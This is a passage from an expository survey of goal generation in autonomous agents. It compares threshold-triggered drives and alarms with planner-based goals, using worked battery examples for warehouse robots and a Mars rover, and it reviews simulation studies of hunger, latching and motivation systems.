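- *s*, the latest sensible start, which is the deadline minus the time that the work should take.
- *i*₀, the intensity at the delay time, and *i*ₘ, the maximum intensity.

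The intensity is zero before *d*. Between *d* and *s* it rises in a straight line:

*f*(*t*) = *i*₀ + (*i*ₘ − *i*₀) × (*t* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*)

An alarm's maximum intensity reflects the importance of the goal, while its rise towards that maximum reflects urgency. Norman and Long illustrate the difference with Dudley, a hero who is hungry at lunchtime while Nell lies tied to a railway track in front of an approaching train. Both his alarms are close to their maximum, but the maximum for saving Nell is far higher.

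The agent considers a goal when its alarm reaches a threshold, which is the same for all alarms and rises as the agent gets busier. Time that the agent has already committed to other work also counts. If *c* stands for the effect of those commitments, the trigger rule is:

consider *g* when *f*(now + *c*) ≥ threshold

In effect, the agent looks up how intense the alarm will be once it has met its commitments. Someone about to cross a desert should think about water even if they have just had a drink, because they won't be able to get any on the way.

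Suppose that an order must be ready by noon, that preparing it takes an hour and that nobody should start before 9:00. The latest sensible start is 11:00. If the intensity rises from 2 at 9:00 to 8 at 11:00, it gains 3 an hour, and the agent considers the order at these times:

| Threshold | No other commitments | Half an hour committed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10:00 | 9:30 |
| 8 | 11:00 | 10:30 |
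| 9 | Never | Never |

With a threshold of 8, the shift makes the agent think about the order at 10:30. That leaves just enough time to do the half-hour job and start on the order by 11:00. With a threshold of 9, the agent ignores the order unless something changes, however close the deadline gets.

Events can change the intensity directly. An opportunity to achieve the goal temporarily raises it, and so does a danger, such as a failed plan or a false assumption about when something will happen. This increase may trigger the alarm early.

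A triggered alarm only makes the agent consider the goal. If the agent decides to act on it, the intensity drops and then recovers, so the agent checks on the goal again later. The agent may have to drop a goal with a firm deadline when the deadline passes, but a goal with a soft deadline keeps returning until the agent achieves it or gives it up. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, likewise hold that an agent in an unpredictable environment needs to re-evaluate its current goals regularly.

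### An order and a restocking job

In an example from Norman and Long's simulated warehouse, the agent has a D-goal to meet a customer's order and an R-goal to restock an item. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | The customer's order | Restocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The alarm exists, with an intensity of zero | The alarm has not triggered |
| 5 | The intensity starts to rise | |
| 20 | The customer arrives early; the intensity jumps over the threshold and the agent starts work | The threshold rises |
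| About 35 | The agent is still working on the order | The intensity reaches its maximum of 1, below the threshold |
| 38 | The agent finishes | The threshold starts to fall |
| About 40 | The alarm triggers again; the agent sees that it has met the order and deletes the alarm | |
| 50 | | The threshold has fallen far enough, and the agent starts restocking |

The early arrival counts as a danger because the agent had assumed the customer would come later. Without the early arrival, the order would have kept rising gradually. The restocking alarm then has to wait about fifteen units after its peak. The alarm gets no preference or penalty for coming from replenishment. If an unimportant order had come in while the agent was restocking in a hurry, the D-goal would have waited.

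The delay is sensible if the shelf still has enough stock. If the last box left the shelf at time 42, the maximum of 1 would be out of date, and the agent would keep waiting unless one of its demons was monitoring the shelf. The alarm for the order also remains for about two time units after the agent has met the order, because the alarm's intensity depends on time and the agent doesn't check the goal until the alarm triggers.

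The system also depends on estimates of how long each job will take. Norman and Long accept that an agent may start too late if it underestimates this time, and they compare its estimates to the habit of allowing an hour for any journey across London. Their example illustrates the mechanism well, but one sequence of events can't show how often the mechanism makes the agent consider the right goal first.

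### What an alarm leaves out

Norman and Long say that goals from reactive and deliberative sources are indistinguishable in content and function once the agent has generated them, so the planner needs only one procedure for all goals. But an alarm contains a goal and an intensity function, with no record of why the agent has the goal.

Suppose the warehouse agent has the goal "twenty boxes of bolts on shelf 9". The goal may have come from the weekly restocking or from a customer who wants the bolts on Friday. If the customer cancels on Wednesday, the agent should drop the goal only if it came from the customer, but the agent can't tell from the alarm where the goal came from. A goal such as "order 12 met" causes less trouble because its content identifies the customer.

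A goal's origin still matters if the agent deletes the goal by mistake. The replenishment process continually checks for missing R-goals and creates a new alarm for each one, so the weekly goal comes back. A goal that the agent adopted by decision stays deleted unless another event prompts the agent to decide again. The automatic replacement is a nuisance when the warehouse stops selling bolts, because a deleted alarm will keep coming back until someone or something changes the replenishment process.

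Norman and Long address part of this problem with temporary R-goals. The agent can turn a reliable customer's regular order into a goal that recurs automatically, but only for as long as it believes the customer is reliable and still wants the goods. A demon signals the replenishment process when this belief no longer holds. The agent therefore keeps a reason for the goal, but stores it in the replenishment process, which the planner doesn't check.

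A student who wants to pass a course may have a regular goal of attending lectures. The timetable triggers this goal, so it is reactive each time it arises, but it matters only as a means of passing. If the student leaves the course and nothing updates the timetable, the goal will keep returning every week with no purpose.

A designer could add a third item to each alarm, a list of the agent's reasons for having the goal. Beaudoin and Sloman's index of actions and motives would contain much the same information. Storing the list is easy, but the agent would have to update it whenever a reason lapsed, which takes some of the time that alarms are meant to save. The updates would be worthwhile in the bolts example, because when the customer cancelled, the agent would cross one reason off the list, find the weekly restocking still on it, and keep the goal.

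## Should goal generation sit outside the planner or inside it?

In Norman and Long's warehouse, an automatic process creates the restocking goal, and the planner only has to work out how to achieve it. The earlier battery rule works the same way. It posts the goal "be charged", and a planner that has no information about batteries finds a route to the charger. A designer could instead leave out the rule and give the planner a model of the battery. The planner would then add a visit to the charger to any plan that needed one.

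Each arrangement can fail in cases where the other succeeds. Suppose a robot's battery holds 100 units, the robot normally uses 1 unit per metre, and a rule adds the goal "be charged" when the charge falls to 30.

The robot leaves its charger with 70 units to inspect a shelf 45 metres away. When its charge falls to 30 units, it is 40 metres from the charger and turns back, but the return takes 40 units, so it stops 10 metres short. A planner with a model of the battery would have calculated that the trip needs 90 units and charged the robot first, and the robot would have returned with 10 units left.

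Now suppose the robot starts with a full battery, but the planner underestimates the energy needed to cross the floor. It plans an 80-metre loop that never takes the robot more than 15 metres from the charger, and allows 80 units for it. Rubber matting on the floor has raised energy use to 1.5 units a metre, so the loop needs 120. A robot that only follows the plan runs out after about 67 metres. The 30-unit rule would trigger after about 47 metres. The return then uses at most 22.5 units, so the robot gets back with at least 7.5.

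The rule uses the actual charge, so a wrong estimate of the floor doesn't affect it, but it ignores the distance to the charger. The plan accounts for that distance but relies on the estimate.

### How high does the threshold have to be?

A rule outside the planner must leave the robot enough charge for the longest return it might have to make. Let *θ* be the threshold, *c* the true cost per metre, and *D* the greatest distance from the charger at which the rule could trigger. The robot is safe if

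*θ* ≥ *c* × *D*

On the matting, *c* × *D* is 1.5 × 15 = 22.5, so a threshold of 30 is enough. On the trip to the shelf, the rule triggers at 40 metres, where the return takes 40, so 30 is too low. A designer can measure distances on a map, but *c* has to be accurate, even for matting that nobody has laid yet.

The designer does not need to know *c* if the threshold is set higher, but the robot then turns back sooner. With a threshold of 35, the robot on the way to the shelf turns back at 35 metres with 35 units and just reaches the charger. A robot that turns back with half the charge it started with can retrace its path on any floor, because it has as much left as it has used. This assumes that the way back uses no more charge than the way out, which would be false if the charger were at the top of a ramp. A robot following this rule can use only half its charge before it has to turn back.

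Many robots check such rules only between actions. If a single action can use up to *a* units of charge, the charge may be as much as *a* units below the threshold when the rule triggers, so the condition becomes *θ* ≥ *c* × *D* + *a*.

A safe threshold can still waste energy. With a threshold of 45, the robot that starts with 70 units turns back after 25 metres, charges fully and sets out again. It travels 140 metres in total to inspect a shelf, whereas a planner would have made the round trip in 90. The rule keeps the robot from running flat, but not from starting a trip it can't finish.

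### A Mars rover with its motivations outside the planner

Coddington designed the same Mars rover both ways. The rover moves between eight waypoints, photographs objects for a science team on Earth and sends the pictures to a lander. It can recharge at waypoints 1 and 5.

In one rover design, the planner has no information about the battery or any other resource. A separate component contains the rover's "motivations", each of which monitors a variable and posts a goal when the variable crosses a threshold. Four are listed here, ordered by how much harm Coddington says neglecting them would do.

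| Motivation | Variable | When it posts a goal | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge, at most 100 | Below 40 | Recharge |
| Relocalise | Distance since the rover last fixed its position | Above 60 | Fix its position again |
| Communicate data | Free storage for images, at most 30 | Below 10 | Send the images to the lander |
| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Take a panoramic image |

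Each motivation also has an importance, which can change with the situation. A flat battery would strand the rover permanently, while a late panorama would do almost no harm, so a rover with a low battery recharges before it photographs an interesting rock. Coddington intended another component, goal arbitration, to choose among the goals when the rover could not achieve them all, but left the method for later work.

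In her example, the science team asks for images of two objects. The planner produces a plan, and the rover begins to carry it out. By the time it has taken the first image, 116 units of time have passed, so "acquire data" posts the goal of taking a panorama. The planner adapts the rest of the plan to include this goal, the rover takes the panorama, and the timer returns to zero.

The rover then passes through waypoint 5, where it could recharge. Its charge is exactly 40, which is not below the threshold, so it drives on. "Conserve energy" posts its goal only when the rover reaches waypoint 3 with 30 units, and the charger is now 10 units behind it. A planner with a model of the battery could have charged the rover at waypoint 5.

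A more serious problem, Coddington reports, is that the battery may run out after the rover acquires the goal but before it reaches a charger. Her planner made this worse because it often put a new goal at the end of the plan. If it did so here, the rover would first go on to waypoint 8, which uses 10 units, and take the second image, which uses 5. It would then have 15 units left, but the route back through waypoint 3 to the charger takes 20.

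The threshold condition above assumes that the robot heads for the charger as soon as the rule triggers. If the planner can schedule other work first, the threshold must leave enough charge for that work too. Coddington suggests either setting very cautious thresholds or having the planner achieve goals triggered this way as soon as possible. The second option seems better for the battery, because no fixed threshold is safe if the planner can add any amount of work before recharging.

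The separate motivations also have the important advantage that they keep posting goals after the rover has taken both images, so it continues to take panoramas, send them to the lander and recharge. This matters on Mars, where a rover is often out of contact with the people who give it instructions. In *MADbot*, Coddington et al. (2005) had already objected that most planning research assumed that goals come from outside and that the planner can stop once it has achieved them.

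### The same rover with its motivations inside

In the other design, the planner's description of each action includes its effects on the battery, the storage and so on. The thresholds become preconditions. For driving, they amount to this:

```
The rover may NAVIGATE from y to z only if, on arrival,
    battery charge              >= its threshold
    time since last panorama    <= its threshold
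    distance since last fix     <= its threshold
```

If the next drive would take the rover's charge below its threshold, the planner has to insert a recharge first. The planner, not a separate rule, creates the subgoal "be charged" because the rover can't reach its destination otherwise, so the motive is deliberative. The same goal was reactive in the design with separate motivations.

This prevents the rover from planning a trip it doesn't have the charge to complete, if the model is correct. But it gives the planner a much harder problem. Coddington tried three planners with all four motivations in the model. Metric-FF reported that it could find no plan, and LPG-td was still searching when it reached the 30-minute limit. Only SGPlan found a plan, which kept every variable within its limits but contained unnecessary actions. With only one or two motivations in the model, Metric-FF and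 LPG-td found plans quickly.

Whether a plan exists can depend on the thresholds and the map. When Coddington removed the charger at waypoint 5, SGPlan could no longer solve the problem unless she increased the charge the rover got from recharging. The threshold may explain this. The rover has to go to waypoint 4 to calibrate its camera, which uses 38 units each way from waypoint 1 by the route in her first example. A full battery is enough for the 76-unit round trip, but if the threshold is 40, as in the other design, the rover can use only 60 units between charges.

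A threshold written as a precondition can also trap the rover. Suppose driving through soft sand uses more power than the model predicts and the charge falls to 35, with a charger 10 units away. Every drive would end below 40, so the preconditions rule out all of them. The planner would find no plan, even though the rover has enough charge to reach the charger. A better precondition would require enough charge to reach the nearest charger after each drive, plus a margin for error, and would let the rover use up the margin when driving to a charger.

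The rover also stops acting on its own, because its motivations only restrict plans and it has nothing to plan for until someone gives it a goal. It won't take a panorama however long it sits idle, since the time limit applies only when it is planning for some other goal.

### Which needs belong where?

Coddington proposes a hybrid in which the planner handles the battery and the need to relocalise, since neglecting either could leave the rover unable to function. The motivations to take panoramas and transmit data would stay outside the planner and keep the rover busy when it has no instructions. This would also leave the planner with only two of the four constraints, which all her planners could probably manage.

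The proposal handles bad planning well but a bad model less well. The robot whose battery was represented only in the planner's model ran flat on the rubber matting. The hybrid has the same weakness in handling the most critical need. Coddington keeps a "safety" motivation outside the planner because nobody can predict when an action will fail. But it responds only after an action has failed, and if the battery is already flat, it is too late for the robot to recharge.

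Both the planner and a rule outside it should therefore generate charging goals. The planner would schedule charging in the normal way, with a margin, and the rule would post an emergency goal if the charge fell below a lower threshold. The rule never triggers if the model is accurate. When it does trigger, the planner should drop its other work and send the agent straight to a charger. The lower threshold must still satisfy *θ* ≥ *c* × *D*. The rule adds little computation because it only compares two numbers.

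Few researchers have studied in general terms how to combine goal generation with planning. Grosinger et al., in *Making Robots Proactive Through Equilibrium Maintenance*, observe that work on goal reasoning has focused on generating and selecting goals, while work on planning has focused on achieving them. They tested their method for connecting the two on a robot in a smart home.

### Acting after a violation or before it

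A designer can also store the need itself as a maintenance goal, such as "the battery is above 20%", and then decide when the agent should act on it. *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) develops two approaches for BDI agents. An agent with a reactive maintenance goal acts to restore the condition only once it is false, while an agent with a proactive one acts when it predicts that the condition will become false.

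An agent with the maintenance goal of keeping its battery charged can form the motive to recharge in two ways. The motive is reactive if a low battery reading triggers it. It is deliberative if the agent works out that its next errand would drain the battery and decides to charge first as a means of maintaining that goal.

To make such predictions, the agent needs to estimate the resources its errands will use. In *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) use a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its own subgoals. The agent attaches estimates of resource use to the tree and updates them as it acts. If the estimates imply that a science experiment would leave the rover without enough charge to return to base, the rover can suspend or abandon the experiment. It may also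 find that it can safely finish only some of its errands.

In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared the approaches of Duff and his co-authors on a simulated rover. The rover moves on a 20 by 20 grid with a recharging depot at the centre. Each move uses 1 unit of charge, and a full battery holds 40. The rover starts at the depot and has to visit between one and fifteen randomly chosen cells.

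The reactive rover had to return to the depot when its charge fell to 20. No cell is more than 20 moves from the depot, so this threshold is just high enough to cover the longest return. The proactive rover only had to keep enough charge to get back from wherever it was. It also estimated how much charge each visit would use before setting out, and recharged first if it would otherwise have had to turn back halfway.

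Wu and his co-authors also gave both kinds of maintenance goal to their own scheduler. Before each action, it simulates many possible continuations and chooses the action that leads to the best results. The simulations can show, for example, that one move would bring the rover closer to two of its destinations.

All four rovers visited all their cells, so the comparison was of battery use, averaged over 100 runs. The two rovers with the new scheduler used less battery than the two from Duff and his co-authors, and the difference grew with the number of cells to visit. With either scheduler, the proactive rover used less than the reactive one.

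Some of the proactive advantage probably came from the different conditions. A reactive rover with 20 units has to go home even if it is only 3 cells from the depot, where the proactive rover would still have 17 units to spare. A reactive rule could have the same flexibility if it compared the charge with the distance home at every step. That rule would need a map but would not have to predict what the rover would do next. It would still let the rover set out on errands it had to abandon.

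The rover with a reactive goal and the new scheduler also did better than the proactive rover without the scheduler. So in this task, how the rover organised its work affected its battery use more than whether it charged before or after the threshold.

In this simulation, every move used exactly 1 unit of energy, so the rover's estimates for its moves could not be wrong in the way the estimate for the rubber matting was. The results show that prediction saves energy when the model is right, but not which rover would survive a mistake in the model. White et al. (2017) tested prediction in a less reliable simulation, a delivery network where a failure could leave an agent less capable. Agents that changed their plans before an expected failure achieved more of their goals than agents that replanned only afterwards. Preventing a failure matters more when the failure makes recovery harder, as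 a flat battery does.

An agent can also correct its predictions as it carries out a plan. Tech Briefs describes lunar rover software that checks the astronauts' plan against the available energy before they follow it. Earlier versions detected a problem only when it occurred. The newer one can predict during the drive that faults or ground conditions have made part of the plan impossible, while the crew still has several ways to respond.

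The same method would have helped the robot on the matting. After 10 metres it would have found that it had used 15 units instead of 10, and it could have recalculated that the loop would use 120. The planner could then have added a stop at the charger without the 30-unit rule. But something has to make the planner recalculate. A rule that does so whenever the gauge differs from the forecast is also a reactive mechanism outside the planner, although it triggers recalculation rather than a trip to the charger.

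### A planner that has rewards instead of goals

Coddington's rover did nothing without instructions when its motivations were inside the planner, because they were built in as limits. By contrast, a planner that looks for rewards can always find something to do.

In *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, Liu and Schubert (2011) describe an agent they built called ME ("Motivated Explorer"), which does whatever it expects to contribute most to its total reward. It never pursues a goal for its own sake, so in the terms of the earlier dispute over reward, all its motives are reward-based by design.

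ME lives in a simulated town with a home, a school, a gym, a plaza and a company. It starts out hungry and without money, and it can't cook or swim. Eating earns it 4 times its current hunger in points, and sleeping earns 4 times its fatigue. It gets 10 points for working and 3 for playing the piano, and loses 20 for leaving a user's question unanswered. These values serve as drives, but they have no threshold. Plans that include a meal become more attractive as ME gets hungrier.

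Before each action, ME considers sequences of up to three actions, with at most five options for the first, four for the second and three for the third. It adds up the rewards and costs of each sequence, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the result and starts again. It can therefore exploit an unexpected opportunity without a rule that posts a goal.

In ten runs of 40 actions each, Liu and Schubert's ME averaged 1,260.85 points. A version that chose at random among the available actions averaged −627.65, and its results varied widely. This shows that looking ahead helped, but an agent that acts at random is not a reactive agent. It has no motive generators, so hunger doesn't affect which of the available actions it chooses. A direct comparison of the two sources of motives would need a reactive agent as the baseline.

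They also made ME pursue a single goal, eating pasta that it had cooked itself. To do this without changing the architecture, they had to give it false expected rewards of 50 points for each kind of action that led towards the pasta and zero for any other. The simulation still kept score with the real values, and this version averaged 193 points.

The difference between 1,260.85 and 193 overstates how much ME lost by pursuing a single goal, because the single-goal runs were shorter. The single-goal run that Liu and Schubert print ends with the meal after 14 actions and 187 points, about 13 points per action. A normal run that they print scored 1,288 in 40 actions, about 32 per action. ME still scored more than twice as many points per action when it was free to sleep, swim and answer questions. But all those activities counted toward its score, so an agent that ignored most of them was bound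 to lose points.

ME's foresight is also shorter than its behaviour suggests. In the normal run, it takes its first cooking lesson as its 6th action and eats its first home-cooked meal as its 28th. It looks only three actions ahead, so it can't have taken the lesson for the sake of the meal. It took the lesson because Liu and Schubert had made lessons rewarding in themselves. They say that a designer may attach rewards to actions that tend to lead to good outcomes later. The designer has then done part of the planning in advance, much as whoever wrote the battery rule did by choosing a threshold.

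A longer search would reduce the need for such help, but the time it takes grows quickly. When Liu and Schubert tested the agent on the Tower of Hanoi, it solved the three-disk puzzle in about 0.3 seconds by looking four moves ahead. For four disks, it looked eight moves ahead and took about 55 seconds. It examined up to 9,840 states before each move, although the puzzle has only 81 distinct states. Liu and Schubert note that they could have made the search faster by removing duplicates.

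The limited search could leave a robot with a flat battery. Suppose the robot on its way to the shelf planned like ME, could look only 15 metres ahead, and lost reward only if its battery went flat. It would first foresee a flat battery when it had 15 units left. By then it would have travelled 55 metres and be on its way back from the shelf, with 35 metres still to go and too little charge to cover them. The designer could make it look further ahead, or could subtract reward whenever the charge was below 45 units. Subtracting reward would take less computation, but it would bring back the battery threshold, this time in the reward function.

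## What have experiments comparing the two found?

Liu and Schubert compared their planner only with an agent that acted at random. Scheutz and Logan (2001), in *Affective versus Deliberative Agent Control*, tested planning agents against stronger competitors, which made no plans but whose behaviour varied with internal states such as hunger. They found no net benefit from planning.

Agents in these simulations live on a flat surface, where they have to find food to survive and reproduce. The experimenters count how many agents of each kind are alive after many generations. Scheutz describes the designs in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*. Reactive agents head for food with a pull of constant strength. In affective agents, an internal state strengthens or weakens the pull. Deliberative agents plan routes to collect food more efficiently.

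Scheutz reports that very simple planning did not improve overall performance, and that it compared even less well once he took into account the processing it required. He bases this on the study with Logan, an earlier one by Scheutz, Sloman and Logan (2000), *Emotional States and Realistic Agent Behavior*, and a later one by Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2002), *Steps Towards a Systematic Investigation of Possible Evolutionary Trajectories*. In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) also say that the deliberative agents did less well in a surprising variety of environments, but they call for much more investigation.

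### How much can planning cost?

Scheutz distinguishes the cost of keeping a component in existence, the cost of running it, and the cost of single operations such as starting or interrupting a process. He then judges a design by its performance divided by its total cost. On this measure, planners beat agents with simple drives only if

performance(planners) / performance(drives) > cost(planners) / cost(drives)

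If the same area supports either 24 planners or 20 agents with drives, the planners do better relative to the resources used if each takes less than 20% more resources to run. In Scheutz's account, the planners had no such lead even before their processing was counted, so counting it made their result worse but doesn't fully explain it.

Most of these studies used a single overall cost, and Scheutz recommends repeating them with the different costs separated. The right values depend heavily on the agent's body. If a warehouse robot's motors draw 200 watts and its computer draws 20, a planner that doubles the computer's power use raises the total from 220 watts to 240. The planner saves energy if it shortens the robot's working time by more than about 8%. In a small animal whose muscles and nervous system use equal amounts of energy, doubling the nervous system's use raises the total by half,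 so planning would have to save more than a third of the time.

Dividing results by the amount of processing can also be unfair to planners. If processing uses up energy that the agents in a simulation get from food, the number of survivors already reflects that processing, and dividing by it counts it twice.

The world may have made planning less useful. In the version that Scheutz and Sloman describe, uneaten food eventually disappears and some of the deadly objects move, so a route can be out of date before the agent finishes it. A planner would probably do better if food stayed in place behind walls, where an agent that simply moves towards food can get stuck.

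The comparison with route planners concerns how agents get food more than how they come to want it. A reactive drive could have started the search in every agent, including those that then planned a route. The result is evidence that a simple route planner isn't worth using in that world, but it provides little evidence about whether the goal of eating should come from a drive or from reasoning.

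Scheutz also reports a case where a little calculation helped. When two agents wanted the same food, one had to give way or both had to fight. Some agents kept a tally of their wins and losses and used it to decide who should get the food. More of these agents survived than any other type, including agents with a fixed tendency to avoid their own kind and seek conflict with others. Keeping a tally requires hardly any memory and no search through future actions, so it isn't deliberation by Sloman's strict standard.

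### Does hunger help an agent survive?

Scheutz and Sloman left planners out of their main experiments and tested whether a drive is worth having. Their agents move around a square of about 800 by 800 units. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or touches a deadly object or another agent. Agents can have offspring once they are 250 time steps old. The offspring appear near the parent and take their starting energy from it.

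Each agent works out its direction of movement by adding two vectors:

direction = *g* × *D* + *f* × *F*

*D* combines the directions and distances of nearby dangers, and *F* does the same for food. The weights *g* and *f* determine how strongly each affects the agent. Reactive agents have constant weights, so they always go for food. Affective agents have an extra component that changes *f* according to their energy level. They go for food when their energy is low and otherwise tend to avoid it, which also keeps them away from other agents seeking it.

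This "hunger" is a number that changes another number. Like the needs in Tyrrell's network, it works as a drive without producing a motive.

Scheutz and Sloman ran each test ten times for 10,000 steps, starting with five agents of one kind or five of each. These are the average numbers of survivors in four of their seven environments:

| Deadly objects | Reactive agents alone | Affective agents alone | Reactive agents in competition | Affective agents in competition |
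|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 10 static, 10 moving | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 static, 30 moving | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 50 static, 50 moving | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Reactive agents lived quite well alone in the safer environments but almost never survived alongside the others. In the mixed groups, they averaged 1.6 survivors over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.06, which means that 16 survived in one run and none in the other nine. Scheutz argues in *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control* that testing each kind of agent separately can't show how they would do in a mixed group, and the environment without deadly objects is a good example.

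With one resource, hunger benefited affective agents' descendants more than the agents themselves. Affective agents won when agents could reproduce, but Scheutz and Sloman also ran the simulation without reproduction, counting survivors after a fixed time or measuring average lifespan. Reactive agents then almost always did slightly better, even though they ignore information about their energy that affective agents use. An agent that waits until it is hungry takes a risk, because there may be no food nearby when it starts looking. But it also tends to stay away from crowds, so its offspring start life with fewer competitors around them.

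The result changes again when agents need water as well as food. Reactive agents always head for whichever is nearest, so they can run out of water while they keep eating. They can hardly survive even without competitors, and they lose to affective agents even when agents don't reproduce. An agent with two needs has to favour the more pressing one at least some of the time, and it can do this with very little computation by varying how strongly food and water attract it.

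The advantage also depends on the food supply. It grew when Scheutz and Sloman doubled the rate at which food appeared and shrank when they lowered it, since waiting is a poor strategy when food is scarce. At half the normal rate or less, neither kind of agent could survive in crowded environments.

### Does hunger evolve?

To test whether selection would produce hunger, Scheutz and Sloman set the link between the energy sensor and the food weight to a random starting value. Each offspring had a one-in-three chance of having this value slightly raised or lowered. A positive value makes the agent seek food more when its energy is low, as hunger does.

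Positive values became established in five of ten runs in the environment with no deadly objects, but in only two of ten with 30 static and 30 moving deadly objects. In the two most dangerous environments, no agent with the link survived. Random starting values often made the agents navigate poorly, and later generations had no time to improve.

In another version, the population began with reactive agents only, and each of their offspring had a one-in-four chance of having the link. No reactive agent was left at the end of any run. An average of 17.9 agents with the link survived in the environment with no deadly objects, and only 1 in the most dangerous environment.

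These runs show that selection can find a good setting for hunger within about 40 generations, but not how the parts could arise. Scheutz and Sloman supplied the energy sensor and the component it feeds, and explicitly assumed that evolution could add such a component. Selection only had to find the sign and strength of one connection.

In Scheutz's follow-up, agents needed both food and water, and a small neural network set the weights. Each condition had 20 runs of 100,000 steps, starting with 20 reactive agents. Hunger was usually the most common state to evolve. Thirst evolved much less often, partly because water was easy to find. So selection produces a drive for a need only if the need is hard enough to meet that some agents die from ignoring it.

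The evidence for other states is less clear. In *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, Scheutz gives fear and anger as examples of states very likely to evolve in certain environments, but in his later review he makes this claim only for fear.

### How long should a drive stay active?

An agent with several drives also has to stop serving one need in time to serve the others. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2008), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, use "latch" for a gap between the level that starts a drive and the level that stops it, as in the warehouse robot's battery rule. They tested how an agent should handle a latch when something interrupts the agent.

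Their five simulated animals eat, drink, groom each other and explore. Eating and drinking have the highest priority, and the animals explore only when they have nothing else to do. Each need has a level that falls by 0.1 per step and rises by a net 1 per step while the animal is satisfying it. A drive starts when the level falls below 200. Rohlfshagen and Bryson compared three rules for stopping:

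```
NO LATCH:        stop as soon as the level is back at 200

STRICT LATCH:    stop only when the level reaches 300

FLEXIBLE LATCH:  stop when the level reaches 300, or
                 when something interrupts and the level
                 is already above a middle threshold
```

In the first simulation, food and water are as far apart as possible, and an interruption forces the animal to leave the source it is using. The table shows how many of 5,000 steps an animal spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, averaged over 15 trials. It had to spend most of the remaining steps walking to places where it could do these things. The results for the flexible latch are from its best setting.

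| Rule | No interruptions | 1 per activity | 3 per activity | 5 per activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latch | 886 | | | |
| Strict latch | 3,498 | 2,627 | 1,493 | 1,028 |
| Flexible latch | | 3,195 | 2,906 | 2,666 |

Without a latch, the animals went back and forth between food and water and never groomed or explored. An animal loses 500 units of energy over the run and gains 1.1 from each bite, so it needs about 455 bites to break even. The animals in every condition took roughly that many, but they differed in how much they walked between meals.

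A strict latch reduces walking as long as interruptions are uncommon. Suppose an animal is driven away from its food when its level is 295 and it needs only five more units. The next source may be 212 steps away, and the walk uses up 21 units, so the animal arrives needing 26. With five interruptions per activity, animals with a strict latch groomed once on average and never explored, which is nearly as bad as having no latch.

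The flexible latch lets the animal leave with 295 units and do something else. Even with five interruptions per activity, animals with this rule groomed 474 times and spent 1,222 steps exploring. The middle threshold worked best when set to the starting threshold of 200, though many of the differences between values were not statistically significant. An interrupted animal should therefore give up the activity unless its level is low enough to start the drive anyway. This setting also leaves the designer with one fewer number to choose.

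In a second simulation, food and water were scattered at random and ran out as the animals used them, so the interruptions came from the environment. The flexible latch still helped, with 2,697 useful steps compared with 2,131 for the strict latch. Nearly all the gain was in exploring, and the difference in grooming was not significant. With a narrow latch of 10 units instead of 100, flexibility made no real difference, because an interrupted animal was never far from its upper limit.

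No animal died in the second simulation, so it measured how well the animals used their time rather than whether they survived. The measure also favours rules that save time, because an animal with nothing else to do explores, and exploring counts as useful.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson did not compare their rule with a planner, so their claim that leaving such decisions to planning would put a high load on the agent is plausible but untested in their work. They did show that some benefits of commitment don't require a plan. A latch steadies a drive much as an adopted plan steadies the agent that Bratman and colleagues designed, and the interruption rule serves some of the same purpose as the override in that design. Unlike the attention filter, the rule applies to a motive or drive that the agent is already acting on.

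Even with the rule, an agent loses more time as interruptions increase, and adding drives adds interruptions because a higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower one. Rohlfshagen and Bryson conclude that an agent should have only a few drives that compete in this way.

### Removing a motivation system

*la VIDA* (Addison, 2024) used an ablation test, which compares a system with a version that lacks one of its parts. The system is Alfred, a simulated household robot that chooses its own goals. When its list of adopted goals gets too short, Alfred ranks the goals in a library and adopts the top one. In the full version, which includes a motivation system, the ranking depends partly on how well each goal fits Alfred's personality, values and past experience. Alfred's profile gives the highest possible score to achievement, for example, and the lowest to pleasure.

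Addison ran each version 100 times, in sessions of up to seven goals, and added up the utility of the goals Alfred achieved. Utility measures, from 0 to 20, how much a goal benefits Alfred and its surroundings. In Addison's chart of the averages, the version with the motivation system did better overall.

But the two versions had different goals to choose from. The baseline Alfred worked in a family home and had three goals, while the Alfred with motivations was stranded on an island and had six.

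| Goal | Utility | Available at home | Available on the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | No | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | No | Yes |
| Maintain self | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | No | Yes |
| Replenish energy | 4 | Yes | Yes |

If the shared goals had the same utility in both places, the average utility of a goal was 9 at home and 11 on the island. A robot with no motivation system that picked goals at random and always achieved them would therefore have scored 22% more on the island. Two of the island's goals were worth more than the best goal at home, which was worth 13. Addison generated the utilities at random once and then reused them, so another draw could have made the island's extra goals worthless.

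The test therefore can't show whether the motivation system helped. Addison calls the results encouraging but far from conclusive, and suggests repeating the experiment with many random sets of values. Researchers would also need to put both versions on the island with all six goals. The journal version, Addison (2025), *La VIDA*, draws the same tentative conclusion and links to the code, so others could run this comparison.

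Even a fair version of this experiment would not compare reactive motives with deliberative ones. In both versions of Alfred, a short list triggers the search for a goal, and Alfred then compares candidates before adopting one. The motivation system only changes how Alfred ranks them.

### What changed along with the source of the motives

To compare reactive and deliberative sources fairly, an experiment would have to change how a motive arises and keep everything else the same. These experiments changed other things:

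| Experiment | Source of the motive or drive | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Logan | A need for food, built into every agent | Whether the agents planned routes, and what their processing cost |
| Scheutz and Sloman | A constant or varying pull towards food | Whether the agents used their energy level |
| Rohlfshagen and Bryson | The same drives throughout | When an activity stopped |
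| Addison | A ranked list of goals in both versions | The ranking, the world and the available goals |

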